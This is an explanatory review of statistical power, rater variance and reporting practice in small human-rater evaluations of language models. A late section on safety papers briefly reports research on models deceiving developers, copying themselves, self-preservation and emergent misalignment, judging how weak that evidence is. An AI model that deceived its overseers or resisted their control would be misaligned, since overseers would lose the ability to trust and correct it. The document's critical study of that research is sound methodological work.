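# Statistical power and inference in small human-rater studies of model behaviour

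## What a human-rater study measures and how a test reads it

In a human-rater study, people judge the outputs of a computer system, and researchers use those judgements to draw conclusions about the system. Researchers run such studies on language models, the programs behind chatbots, because much of a model's behaviour cannot be checked against a list of correct answers. For example, no such list can settle whether a reply was helpful, a refusal was reasonable or a summary left out something important. The studies tend to be small. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) reports a median of three raters among recent papers on long-form text generation that gave the number.

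When three people rate a hundred answers, their ratings describe only those people's opinions of those answers. To make a claim about the system in general, researchers need statistical inference, the set of methods for reasoning from a limited sample to the population it came from.

### A plain study from start to finish

Suppose researchers want to compare two systems, A and B, which could be two different models or one model before and after a change to its training. They write 100 prompts and collect an answer to each from both systems. A prompt together with its two answers is an item. The researchers recruit three raters (many papers call them annotators or evaluators), hide which system wrote which answer, and ask them to score each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Each rater scores all 200 answers, which makes 600 scores, 300 per system. Statisticians call this a crossed design because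 every rater scores every item.

Suppose the researchers then average the scores and get a mean of 3.4 for A and 3.6 for B. The 0.2-point difference is the effect size, which measures how far apart the systems are. Researchers sometimes divide it by the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a score from the mean, so that they can compare results from a five-point scale with results from a hundred-point scale.

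The 1-to-5 score is a Likert scale, a set of ordered options running from bad to good. Likert scales are the usual choice, and *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites an earlier survey that found them in 82 of 147 studies. The papers covered by *Human Evaluation of Creative NLG Systems* (2021), a survey of work on computer-written poems, stories and similar texts, used scales of three, four, five and seven points, and one used a freely moving slider. *Text Generation* (2024), a broader review, also lists binary (yes-or-no) questions and pairwise comparisons, in which raters pick the better of two answers.

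The format limits what the average can mean. Ratings carry information about how good each answer is, while pairwise choices only place one answer above another, as *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) notes for computer-generated gestures. A forced choice produces a winner even if both answers are terrible. Averaging Likert scores treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, but raters may not see the steps that way. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) notes that early text-generation competitions used continuous scales for this reason. The choice between continuous and discrete scales may matter less than it seems, since Belz and Kow (2011) got similar results from both, though raters preferred the continuous scale.

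### From a difference of 0.2 to a p-value

If the researchers had written a different 100 prompts, the difference might have been 0.1 or 0.35. Sampling error is this variation between possible samples, and the standard error is its typical size. For the mean of n independent observations with standard deviation s, the standard error is s/√n.

In the plain study, the researchers can average the three raters' scores for each answer, then subtract A's average from B's on each prompt. This gives 100 differences with a mean of 0.2. If their standard deviation is 0.9, the standard error is 0.9/√100, or 0.09. Halving the standard error would take 400 prompts, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts.

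A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, here from 0.02 to 0.38. If many teams ran valid studies and computed their intervals this way, 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that 95% is not the probability that this particular interval contains the true difference.

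A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, normally that the true difference is zero. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from zero as the observed one, in either direction, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were true. Here the observed difference is 2.2 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.03. Researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is at or below a significance threshold, usually 0.05, which they are supposed to fix before they see any data.

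The clause about "every other assumption" matters for rater studies because, as Greenland and colleagues stress, a small p-value can arise when the null hypothesis is false or when another assumption is, including one about how people collected the data or chose the analysis. The p-value is also not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, though even people with statistical training make this mistake. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers, statisticians and teachers of methodology, and found persistent misreadings in every group.

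### Power, and the case of the 65% preference

The threshold controls false alarms, but a study can also miss a real difference. Power is the probability, calculated before the study, that the test will give a significant result if a real difference of a stated size exists. Researchers commonly consider power below 80% too low.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with two dialogue systems and a population in which 65% of people always prefer system B. A researcher who does not know this asks a random sample of people to vote once each and tests the null hypothesis that the population is evenly split.

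The calculation has two stages. In the first, the researcher assumes that the null hypothesis is true and finds how many votes for B would count as significant. Under that assumption, votes behave like fair coin tosses. The chance of 18 or more heads in 25 tosses is about 0.022. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in favour of A gives a p-value of 0.043, just under the threshold. Seventeen votes give a p-value of 0.108, so B needs at least 18 of the 25 votes for a significant result.

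In the second stage, the researcher assumes the 65% preference instead of the null hypothesis. B would then receive 16.25 votes on average, fewer than the 18 required. The power is the chance that B receives at least 18 votes, which is 31%.

| | 25 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest votes for B that give a significant result | 18 (p = 0.043) | 61 (p = 0.035) |
| p-value with one vote fewer | 0.108 | 0.057 |
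| Average votes for B if 65% prefer it | 16.25 | 65 |
| Power | 31% | 83% |

The share of votes needed for significance is 72% with 25 people and 61% with 100. The true preference lies between these thresholds, so most samples of 100 people reach significance, but samples of 25 do so only when they overstate the preference by chance.

More complicated designs may not allow such a direct calculation, so Card and colleagues recommend simulation. The researcher assumes a population, draws thousands of simulated samples from it, runs the planned test on each, and calculates the share of tests that come out significant. Either way, the researcher has to assume an effect size that nobody has measured yet. Card and colleagues advise computing power for a range of plausible sizes. They warn against computing it from the observed difference after the study, because the result is only the p-value in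 another form.

Smaller preferences take many more votes to detect. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule of thumb for pairwise votes without ties. Reaching 90% power at the usual threshold takes about 2.63/δ² votes, where δ is the distance of the true preference from 50%. Detecting a 65% preference (δ = 0.15) therefore takes about 117 votes, while detecting a 56% preference (δ = 0.06) takes about 731.

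### Why 300 ratings from three people are not 300 observations

In the voting example, each person votes once, and knowing one person's vote doesn't help predict another's. Such observations are independent, which both the coin-toss calculation and the formula s/√n require.

Now suppose three people from the same population cast 100 votes each, one per prompt, and each votes for the same system every time. The 300 votes then reflect only three independent opinions. If two of the people favour B, the count is 200 to 100, and a test that treats the votes as independent gives a p-value below one in ten million. If two favour A, the p-value is equally small but the conclusion is reversed. A will win the majority in about 28% of random samples of three people from this population, and the researchers would then report overwhelming evidence for the less popular system.

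Real raters are less rigid, so the loss of information is usually partial. Treating repeated measurements of one unit as if they came from separate units is a mistake ecologists call pseudoreplication. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies the idea to model evaluation and gives a standard formula for the loss, the design effect, 1 + ρ(n − 1). Here, n is the number of ratings per person and ρ is the correlation between ratings by the same person. Dividing the total number of ratings by the design effect gives the number of independent ratings that would carry the same information. With three people and 100 ratings each, a correlation of 1 reduces 300 ratings to three, and even a correlation of 0.05 reduces them to about 50.

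In a comparison of systems A and B, the correlation that matters comes from raters' preferences between them. A harsh rater who takes a point off every answer lowers both systems' scores equally, so subtracting one score from the other removes the effect. But a rater who likes long answers will favour the wordier system on item after item, and subtraction doesn't remove that preference.

Scores for the same item are also dependent, since three scores for one brilliant answer will all tend to be high. The researchers in the plain study handled this by averaging over raters and keeping one difference per prompt. *GYROval* quotes the same advice for repeated answers to one question, which is to compute the standard error across the question averages. But averaging over raters doesn't account for the dependence among one rater's scores. Suppose the three raters' individual differences are +0.6,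 +0.1 and −0.1, which average to the same 0.2. If these three numbers are the observations, the standard error is 0.21 instead of 0.09, the 95% interval runs from −0.7 to 1.1, and the p-value is 0.44 instead of 0.03. The interval is so wide partly because three observations give a very poor estimate of how much raters vary.

A standard correction, which adjusts the standard error for clusters of related observations, helps little with three raters, because each rater is one cluster and the correction needs about 50 by the convention that *GYROval* cites. Often the data do not allow the correction at all. Pandita and Welty (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, observe that evaluations typically collect three to five ratings per item and keep no persistent identifier for each rater, so later readers cannot tell which scores came from the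 same person.

### These raters, new outputs, new raters

The ratings in the plain study have now produced p-values of 0.03 and 0.44. Both calculations are correct, but they belong to different claims.

The narrowest claim is about these outputs as judged by these raters: the three people gave B's answers to these 100 prompts a higher average score. It needs no test, because the researchers observed everything it covers. A broader claim is that the same three raters would also favour B on new prompts. For this claim the prompts are a sample and the raters are fixed, and the p-value of 0.03 applies. The claim that other people would favour B makes the raters a sample too, and then their disagreement has to enter the standard error. (A claim about a training method, as opposed to one trained model, is wider still. Card and colleagues note that it would have to allow for variation between training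 runs.)

Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, show that the choice of unit of analysis can change which differences between models are significant. They re-examined their own benchmark, in which eight language models summarised the emotion of Bangla sentences in emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers rated every model's output for 290 sentences on a 1-to-5 scale, giving 6,960 ratings. Of the 28 pairwise differences between models, 19 were significant when sentences were the unit of analysis, and none was significant when raters were. Leaving out one rater changed the top-ranked model in two of the three cases, and Claude 3 Haiku came first without one rater and last without another.

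The zero should be read with some caution, because a test on three raters has very little power and would miss all but large and consistent differences. A simpler count is more informative: all three raters agreed on the direction of the difference for only 5 of the 28 pairs, when 7 would be expected if each rater had tossed a coin for every pair. The 19 significant results were sound evidence of how this panel would score more sentences, but they gave almost no reason to expect the same ranking from another panel.

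Readers of an evaluation nearly always want the claim about new raters, because they want to know how people will respond to a system. The exception is when the panel is the whole group of interest, such as the only three editors who will use a tool.

### When the result is not significant

A p-value above 0.05 means only that zero is one of many differences compatible with the data, so Sadab and Sakhawat's rater-level test does not show that the eight systems were equally good. The interval from −0.7 to 1.1 in the plain study contains zero, but it also contains a lead for B of a full point on a five-point scale. In the voting example, nearly two-thirds of the population prefers B, yet a researcher who samples 25 people will get a non-significant result about 70% of the time. Lee concludes from large collections of human votes that inconclusive comparisons often result from too few judgements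 rather than from equal models. Misreading non-significant results as showing no effect is widespread across the sciences, and Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, puts the share of papers that do so at around half.

Researchers can use an equivalence test to show that a difference between two systems is too small to matter, although no finite study can prove that it is exactly zero. In the version that Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests*, they first set a margin for the smallest difference that would matter, say 0.25 points either way, and then run two one-sided tests. One tests the null hypothesis that B is better by at least the margin, and the other tests the null hypothesis that B is worse by at least the margin. If the data reject both, researchers may treat the systems as equivalent for practical purposes. They can get the same result by checking whether the 90%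 confidence interval for the difference lies wholly inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than the usual 95% because each one-sided test uses a 5% significance level.

Combined with the ordinary test, this gives four possible outcomes. The systems may be found to be different, equivalent, both (if a large study detects a trivial difference), or neither (if there are too few data to decide). A non-significant result on the ordinary test alone cannot distinguish the last case from equivalence.

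*TextSeal* (2026) describes a watermark, a hidden statistical signal in a model's text that a detector can find, and its developers wanted to show that readers do not notice it. They collected answers to 6,000 questions in five languages with and without the watermark. Three raters judged each pair without knowing which answer was watermarked, and the majority vote decided the result. The watermarked answer won 643 times, the plain answer won 620 times, and 4,737 pairs were ties. The ordinary test for a difference gave p = 0.54, which alone would have been little evidence that readers do not notice the watermark. The developers then set a margin of 5 percentage points on the difference between the two win rates. The 90% interval ran from −0.6 to +1.4 points, well inside that margin. Arabic alone narrowly failed (p = 0.06) because its interval was wider. It had fewer pairs than the whole study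 and more pairs with a winner than the other languages.

How much such a result shows depends on the margin. Ties made up 79% of the TextSeal pairs, and the developers counted them in the total. A 5-point gap over all 6,000 pairs would mean 300 extra wins, or a split of about 62 to 38 among the pairs where raters had a preference. That margin is generous, though the observed split of 51 to 49 was well within it.

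Other researchers have tied the margin to the spread of the scores. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale, about 0.2 standard deviations, and also reports results for wider margins. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), a study of automatic sound adjustment, uses a margin of 0.25 points on a five-point scale and reports a 90% interval from +0.002 to +0.229. The two systems passed as equivalent, but would have failed with a margin of 0.2. Researchers need to state the margin in advance because choosing it after seeing the interval could let them choose the verdict.

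Narrow margins also need large samples. By Lakens's figures, even if the true difference is exactly zero, a comparison of paired scores needs about 96 pairs for 80% power with a margin of 0.3 standard deviations of the differences, and more than 850 with a margin of 0.1. Those figures assume independent pairs. When three people supply all the ratings, pooling the ratings as if they were independent makes the interval too narrow, which in an equivalence test can lead to a false finding that the systems are equivalent. The 90% interval in the plain study, calculated across its three raters, runs from −0.4 to 0.8, which is too wide to fit within any margin that a user of the systems would accept.

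## Surveys of published papers: how many raters and items, and what is reported

The median of three raters comes from *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, by Mei, Hsu and colleagues, the largest recent survey of how researchers run these studies. They started with 9,172 papers published between 2023 and 2025 at ACL, EMNLP and three regional conferences, the main venues for natural language processing (NLP) research. They looked for papers in which people judge free text written by a model, such as summaries, stories or dialogue, but excluded translation and computer code. A keyword search and a vote among three language models narrowed the set to 1,891. The researchers sampled 356 of these, all from 2024 and 2025, removed 72 that turned out not to fit when read, and coded the remaining 284 by hand.

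The coders answered 37 questions about each paper. Twenty of these form a core list of what a reader would need to judge or repeat the evaluation, from the number of raters to the instructions they received. The coders gave credit for any mention, however little detail it included. If a paper contained several human evaluations, they assessed only the first one described.

### What the 284 papers report

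Half of the papers reported seven or fewer of the 20 core items, although Mei and colleagues expect 15 or 16 to apply to most studies. Only five papers reported more than 13.

Nearly all the papers (98%) named the qualities that raters judged, such as relevance or coherence. The next most commonly reported details were the number of items (85%) and the number of raters (77%). Among the papers that gave these counts, the medians were 170 items and three raters, and item counts ranged from 10 to 23,040. Exactly three raters took part in 32% of these studies and two in 20%. The rater count includes everyone who took part, so it does not show whether every rater judged every item or the raters divided the items among themselves. The item count is also ambiguous because the codebook uses the term "unique examples", and a prompt with answers from two systems could count as one example or two.

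Statistics were much rarer, with only 9.6% of the papers giving a standard error, a standard deviation or a confidence interval for their human ratings. This figure would leave out a paper that reported only a p-value, because the survey question did not cover significance tests. It would include a paper that gave only the standard deviation of its ratings, which does not by itself tell a reader how uncertain the average is. No paper used a power analysis to choose its sample size. Among papers with more than one rater, 51% reported how far the raters agreed, but only 17% of all papers gave the number of items behind the agreement figure.

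None of the 37 questions covers whether raters knew which system had produced a text, so the survey has no figure for blinding. This omission matters because 13% of the papers that described their raters used their own authors, who may well recognise the system that the paper is promoting.

Likert scales, the most common format in older surveys, appeared in 22% of the papers. Yes-or-no judgements appeared in 26%, pairwise comparisons in 22%, and plain numeric scales in 21%. Most published advice on power in rater studies assumes scores on a scale, so it now directly fits fewer than half of the studies.

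LLM judges, language models that rate outputs in place of people or alongside them, are also replacing some human evaluation. By the survey's automatic count, 55% of EMNLP papers on long text included a human evaluation in 2023, and 41% in 2025. Half of the 284 hand-coded papers also used an LLM judge. In some of them, the human ratings served mainly to check the judge. This gives a small panel more influence than it had before, because errors in its ratings can affect every score that researchers then accept from the judge. Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in reporting among those papers.

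### How far to trust the counts

Coding papers is itself a rating task, and the survey's coders did not always agree. Two lead authors and three students did the coding. To measure agreement, the team compared each student's answers on five papers with the leads' agreed answers. On yes-or-no questions they matched 81% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.51. Kappa corrects agreement for chance, so 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The figures are different, 73% and 0.54, in a passage that the survey offers as a template for good reporting. One of the leads later spot-checked 105 of the other coders' papers, which may have caught some errors.

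At that error rate, the true share of papers that report agreement could be several points away from 46%, because a coder can easily overlook an agreement figure in an appendix. The finding that no paper reported a power analysis is more reliable, because the coders would have had to miss every power analysis in the sample for it to be wrong.

The survey's percentages also have sampling error. With 284 papers, the 95% interval for the 46% figure is about 6 points either side, and a count of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. An appendix table lists much smaller standard errors, around a tenth of a percentage point. These match the error from averaging 500 computer resamples, which shrinks with more resamples, rather than the error from sampling 284 papers. The main text gives the correct standard errors, 1 to 3 points.

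Even with better coding, surveys of this kind could show only what papers disclose, not what researchers did. The coders' options were "Yes" and "No or N/A", so a researcher who ran a power analysis but cut it for space is coded the same way as one who never considered it. The codebook of *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), another large assessment of how papers from 2018 to 2025 describe their annotators, likewise makes "Not reported" the default answer for sample size and for where the annotators came from.

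Disclosure also doesn't make a study strong. A paper can state that three people rated 100 items, describe their instructions and pay, and publish the rating interface, even though the study had little chance of detecting the difference it was designed to find. Several of the 20 core items, such as payment and ethics review, bear only indirectly on whether the conclusion follows from the ratings.

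### The same gaps in earlier surveys

Researchers have complained about thin reporting for years. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) reviewed 257 papers about evaluation from 1981 to 2024 and sorted them into 22 recurring concerns. Under human evaluation, they cite *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, a 2020 survey by Howcroft and colleagues that described inconsistent criteria and reporting. Only 24 of the 257 papers dealt with reporting. Many of the 22 concerns are missing from the checklists that conferences ask authors to complete.

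Older surveys also found missing information. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) cites a survey of papers from ACL and INLG, a text generation conference, that found only 57% gave the number of participants. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* checked 66 papers against 29 recommended practices and found that papers followed them 27% of the time on average, though many of those practices concern datasets and automatic metrics, not raters.

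Card and colleagues' survey of EMNLP 2019 is the most useful earlier survey for questions of statistical power. They searched the main conference's papers for the phrase "human eval" and found 86 that compared models using human judgements. These papers contained 97 experiments, of which 51 used Likert scales and 38 used direct comparisons. The table compares their findings with the newer survey's.

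| | EMNLP 2019 (Card and colleagues) | 2024–2025 (Mei and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Most common number of raters | 3 | 3 |
| Number of items | 100 or fewer in 69% | median 170 |
| Number of raters missing | 28% | 23% |
| Number of items missing | 7% | 15% |
| Significance test reported | 24% | not counted |
| Standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval reported | not counted | 9.6% |
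| Power analyses found | 1 | 0 |

The later sample has more items per study and slightly better reporting of raters, but the two samples are too different to establish a trend. The 2019 figures for raters and items come from Likert comparisons at one conference, while the later ones cover every rating format at several conferences and only papers on longer text. In both samples, three raters was the most common choice, and almost no papers used a power analysis to plan the sample. The one power analysis from 2019 was reported in so little detail that Card and colleagues could not work out how it was done.

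They also noted that authors marked the best result in a table with bold type or a star in 63% of the 2019 experiments, more than twice the share that reported any significance test. This habit may partly explain the shortage of tests. Bold type shows which average was highest in the sample, but readers may easily take it as a claim that the system is better.

### How large the reported differences are

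Published results are the obvious source of an effect size for a power calculation. Card and colleagues collected every Likert comparison between a new model and the best existing model in the same paper, which gave 117 comparisons from 41 papers. They converted all ratings to a range from 0 to 1 because the papers used different scales.

The differences varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.12, or about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, which spans four points. The 0.2-point lead in the plain study becomes 0.05 on the common scale, well within the usual range of published results. In Card and colleagues' simulations, studies with three raters were poorly suited to detecting a difference of that size.

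The figure of 0.12 cannot be used directly in a power calculation, because it is the standard deviation of the observed differences, which includes sampling error as well as real variation between systems. If the two are independent, their variances add. Suppose every comparison had a standard error of 0.05, roughly that of the plain study when its three raters are the unit of analysis. Sampling error would then contribute 0.0025 of the total variance of 0.0144, or about a sixth, and the true differences would have a standard deviation of about 0.11. Sampling error would make up a larger share in noisier studies. Few published papers report how much their raters varied, so this share can seldom be calculated.

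The scatter did match sampling theory in one respect, since comparisons with few items gave more extreme results than comparisons with many. Some of the largest published improvements are therefore likely to be partly luck. A researcher who plans a new study around an improvement of that size will recruit too few people, and the study will probably miss the smaller, real difference.

### Looking for publication bias

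Journals, conferences and authors tend to publish favourable results and leave out null or unfavourable ones. This tendency, called publication bias, makes chance results more misleading. Nobody can count the missing studies directly, but their absence can produce detectable patterns in the published results.

Small studies give noisier estimates than large ones, but without selection their errors fall on both sides of the truth, so small and large studies should report the same effect on average. Now suppose only significant results are published. In the voting example, a sample of 25 people can significantly favour B only by overstating the preference, while a sample of 100 can do so without overstating it. Published studies of 25 people would therefore exaggerate B's lead much more than published studies of 100, and across the literature, reported effects would shrink as samples grew.

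Card and colleagues looked for that pattern with Kendall's tau, a measure of correlation that uses only rank order and runs from −1 to 1. Tau is the share of pairs of comparisons in which the one with more items also has the larger effect, minus the share in which it has the smaller effect. They found a tau of −0.07, which means that, leaving ties aside, 53 or 54 of every 100 pairs fitted the pattern of publication bias and the rest went against it. The p-value was 0.32, and they declined to draw a strong conclusion.

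The calculation excluded two comparisons, each with 500 items, in which the new model did much worse than the existing one. Including them would have made the negative correlation stronger. Leaving them out was cautious, since two extreme points could have produced an apparent bias on their own. They also show that at least some comparisons in which the new model did worse were published.

The result does not rule out selection. The p-value implies a standard error of about 0.07 for tau, so the data are compatible with values from about −0.2 to slightly above zero. Even that range is too narrow, because it treats the 117 comparisons as independent when many share a paper and probably raters. The studies also varied little in size. If nearly all of them have about 100 items, selection can inflate all their effects by a similar amount without creating a correlation between size and effect.

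The number of items is also a weak measure of a study's precision. Card and colleagues used it because papers reported it more often than anything else. But when three raters do all the judging, 500 items may provide little more information than 100 about how other people would judge. If two such studies are about equally noisy, selection will exaggerate their effects about equally, and the check will not detect the exaggeration.

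It can also give a false positive, because researchers who expect a large difference may sensibly recruit a small sample, which produces the same negative correlation even when no results are missing. Three-quarters of the 2019 experiments reported no test, so results in this literature may not be selected for significance at all. If researchers instead report only the comparisons that their own model wins, the exaggeration is smaller and harder to detect. Comparing published results with a list of all planned evaluations would work better, but researchers would have to register their plans beforehand.

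### Safety and alignment papers

Of the 284 papers that Mei and colleagues coded, 26 dealt with safety and jailbreaking (getting a model to break its own rules), which tied with summarisation as the second most common subject. Across all the common subjects, the papers gave few details of the evaluation beyond the qualities judged and the numbers of raters and items.

A much larger survey suggests that safety papers rarely include human studies. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. They mainly wanted to find out whether safety research addresses harm to Black communities, but they also recorded what kind of evidence each paper used. Of 2,182 safety papers, 93.8% relied on automated metrics and 1.1%, or about 24 papers, included human studies. Among papers on AI ethics, 10.5% included human studies.

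The true share of safety papers with human raters is almost certainly higher than 1.1%. The models read only titles and abstracts, and researchers have little reason to mention in an abstract that three people checked a hundred outputs. The 26 papers in the other survey, all with human evaluations, came from a sample of a few hundred. Silva and Oduro's figure is a better indication of how seldom safety researchers present human judgement as a main source of evidence. It also leaves out preprints and company reports, where much work on the behaviour of advanced models appears.

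In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) coded ten alignment papers for five practices, as a pilot for a larger, preregistered survey. Nine papers discussed their limitations or remaining risks in some depth. One met the standard for complete reporting, and none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Navaie argues that such verification cannot be common, because the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for zero out of ten is 27.8%.

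That interval accounts for sampling error but not for coding mistakes, which nobody can estimate with a single coder. The measure also disadvantages new papers, which can hardly cite replications that others carry out after publication. The zero therefore shows only that verification rarely comes before publication; it may still happen later. Navaie presents the figures as indicative only. The planned survey will cover at least 30 papers and have two coders.

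Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, judged the quality of studies rather than their reporting. They chose 19 studies of behaviour that could make an AI system hard to control, such as deceiving its developers or copying itself to other computers. Three of the researchers rated each study on whether it measured what it claimed to, covered the whole of the behaviour in question, and had findings that would carry over to real use. They settled disagreements by majority vote. No study earned a high rating for carrying over to real use. The team called the overall evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of losing control.

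This review was itself a three-rater study, and its verdicts depended partly on how strictly the raters scored. They rated the evidence on situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in) as weakly against. Stricter scoring made it strongly against, while more generous scoring could have made it weakly in favour. The raters scored separately but could see assessments written by language models, so their opinions were not fully independent. The choice of studies may also have favoured striking results, because the team selected them partly for their influence. Uuk and colleagues point out that this bias would make the evidence look stronger, and they still found it weak.

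*Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) makes the criticism most relevant to sample size. It examines research that describes model failures in human terms, such as deception or self-preservation. Many studies of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow material makes it behave badly in unrelated situations, test for it with about 50 questions and sometimes fewer than ten. If a model gave one answer to each of 50 questions and five were bad, the rate of bad answers would be 10%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 21%. Sampling more answers to the same questions would give a more precise rate for those questions, but would not show how the model responds to others.

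Gupta and colleagues also re-scored one set of answers with different LLM judges and different cut-offs for what counts as misaligned, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They recommend that humans score subtle judgements, with documented agreement between raters. They also note that some studies mention no manual check of the LLM judge, but they name examples instead of counting cases, so their paper does not establish how common this is.

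DeceptionBench, a set of scenarios for measuring deception in language models, reported 97.1% agreement with human judgements. But Gupta and colleagues found that 18% of its prompts lacked the facts needed to decide whether the model had deceived anyone. A survey of what papers report would have counted the agreement figure in DeceptionBench's favour despite this flaw.

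## Theory and resampled datasets: the separate errors from raters and items

The typical study in Mei and colleagues' survey had three raters and 170 items. Both numbers affect how precisely a study can compare two systems, but extra items do little to reduce the uncertainty from having few raters. A short derivation shows how much each contributes.

### Splitting the error into three parts

In the plain study, K raters score both systems' answers to N prompts. Subtracting A's score from B's for each rater and prompt gives N × K difference scores, and each of them is a sum of four parts:

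difference score = μ + r + t + e

μ is the average difference across the whole population of raters and prompts, which is what the researchers want to know. The rater's leaning, r, is how much more this person favours B than the average rater does. The prompt's leaning, t, is how much better B does on this prompt than on the average prompt. The residual, e, is the rest, such as one rater's unusual reaction to one pair of answers, or a slip of attention.

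The researchers estimate μ by averaging all the difference scores. That average includes the mean of N prompt leanings, which has a variance of σ²(item)/N. It also includes the mean of K rater leanings. Each rater's leaning appears N times in the data, once per prompt, but repeating the same number does nothing to cancel it, so this part has a variance of σ²(rater)/K however many prompts there are. The residuals are all separate, so their mean has a variance of σ²(residual)/(NK). If the three parts are independent, their variances add:

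Var(mean difference) = σ²(item)/N + σ²(rater)/K + σ²(residual)/(NK)

Each σ² is a variance of difference scores, so a rater's general harshness cancels in the subtraction and does not appear in the formula. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, give an equivalent formula for raw scores and versions for a dozen other designs.

### A worked example

Suppose the scores run from 0 to 1, and the difference scores have standard deviations of 0.20 between items, 0.10 between raters and 0.30 for the residual. These values are illustrative and come from no actual study. With 100 items and three raters, the variance is

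0.04/100 + 0.01/3 + 0.09/300 = 0.0004 + 0.0033 + 0.0003 = 0.0040

and the standard error is its square root, about 0.064. Differences between raters make up only 7% of the variance of a single difference score, but 83% of the variance of the mean. Averaging divides the item variance by 100 and the residual variance by 300, but it divides the rater variance by only three.

| | Standard error | Approximate degrees of freedom | 95% interval extends either side by |
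|---|---|---|---|
| 100 items, 3 raters | 0.064 | 2.5 | 0.23 |
| 200 items, 3 raters | 0.061 | 2.2 | 0.24 |
| 100 items, 6 raters | 0.047 | 7.4 | 0.11 |
| 300 difference scores treated as independent | 0.022 | 299 | 0.04 |

Three raters give only a poor estimate of how much raters vary, and the degrees of freedom account for this. Because the three leanings are measured from their own average, they provide two independent pieces of information about the rater variance, or two degrees of freedom. A 95% interval then extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of the usual two. The estimates of the item and residual variances are much better, so the Satterthwaite approximation, which Judd and colleagues use to combine the terms, gives slightly more degrees of freedom here, about 2.5, and an interval of 3.6 standard errors either side.

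Doubling the items therefore doesn't narrow the interval, because the standard error falls only slightly and the poorly estimated rater term makes up an even larger share of it. Doubling the raters cuts the interval's width by more than half. Even with unlimited items, three raters would leave a standard error of 0.058.

Whether to add raters or items depends on the values assumed. Doubling the raters lowers the standard error more than doubling the items whenever σ²(rater)/K is larger than σ²(item)/N. With 100 items, three raters and an item standard deviation of 0.20, the break-even point is a rater standard deviation of about 0.035. If raters' preferences between the two systems vary less than that, doubling the items lowers the standard error more.

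The standard error of 0.022 in the bottom row would be correct if 300 people had each judged a different prompt.

### Crossed and nested designs

The formula assumes a crossed design, but many studies divide the items among raters. If each item goes to only one rater, the items are nested within raters. Other studies mix the two designs, for example by splitting raters into groups that each judge their own batch of items. Judd and colleagues call this a replication design. Their example divides 32 participants and 32 targets (their words for raters and items) into eight groups with four of each, so each participant responds to four targets instead of 32.

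The standard deviations from the worked example give the following standard errors for 100 prompts:

| | People | Prompts per person | Difference scores | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three raters judge every prompt | 3 | 100 | 300 | 0.064 |
| Three raters divide the prompts | 3 | about 33 | 100 | 0.068 |
| Three groups of three raters divide the prompts | 9 | about 33 | 300 | 0.043 |
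| Three new people judge each prompt | 300 | 1 | 300 | 0.027 |

Dividing the prompts among three raters saves two-thirds of the work and reduces precision very little, because the extra ratings would mostly have reduced errors that were already small. But without overlap between raters, the researchers can't measure agreement or tell a prompt that favours B from a rater's odd reaction to that prompt.

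Spreading the same 300 judgements over nine people lowers the standard error by a third. This makes it lower than in the study with six raters and 100 items each, which needed twice as many judgements. The obstacle is usually the cost of finding and training nine people, which a budget counted in judgements leaves out.

Nesting raters within systems is much more harmful. If three people score only A's answers and three others score only B's, subtracting one system's average score from the other's no longer removes the raters' harshness. If harshness has a standard deviation of 0.15, the difference between the two panels' average harshness has a standard error of 0.12, about twice the total error of the crossed study. Giving the systems different prompts causes the same problem with items, since one system may get easier prompts. This can happen when researchers compare logs of real conversations.

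Judd and colleagues also describe a counterbalanced design, in which every rater sees every prompt but only one system's answer to it. Half the raters see A's answer to a given prompt and the other half see B's. Each rater still judges both systems across the prompts, so harshness still cancels. The residual is larger, however, because a rater's particular feelings about a prompt no longer cancel.

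### From word lists to raters

Psychologists met the reverse of this problem in experiments on memory or reading, which might have had many participants but only a few dozen words. Researchers averaged each participant's responses over the words, then tested whether the result would hold for new participants. They had no basis for saying that it would hold for new words, yet they drew conclusions about nouns or verbs in general. The R-bloggers post *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* traces the objection to Coleman in 1964. The objection became widely known through Herbert Clark's 1973 paper, which named the error the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy.

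A fixed effect here covers only the particular cases in the study, while a random effect represents those cases as a sample from a larger population. The psychologists had treated their words as fixed. Researchers who evaluate language models more often use many items and only a few raters, and treat the raters as fixed.

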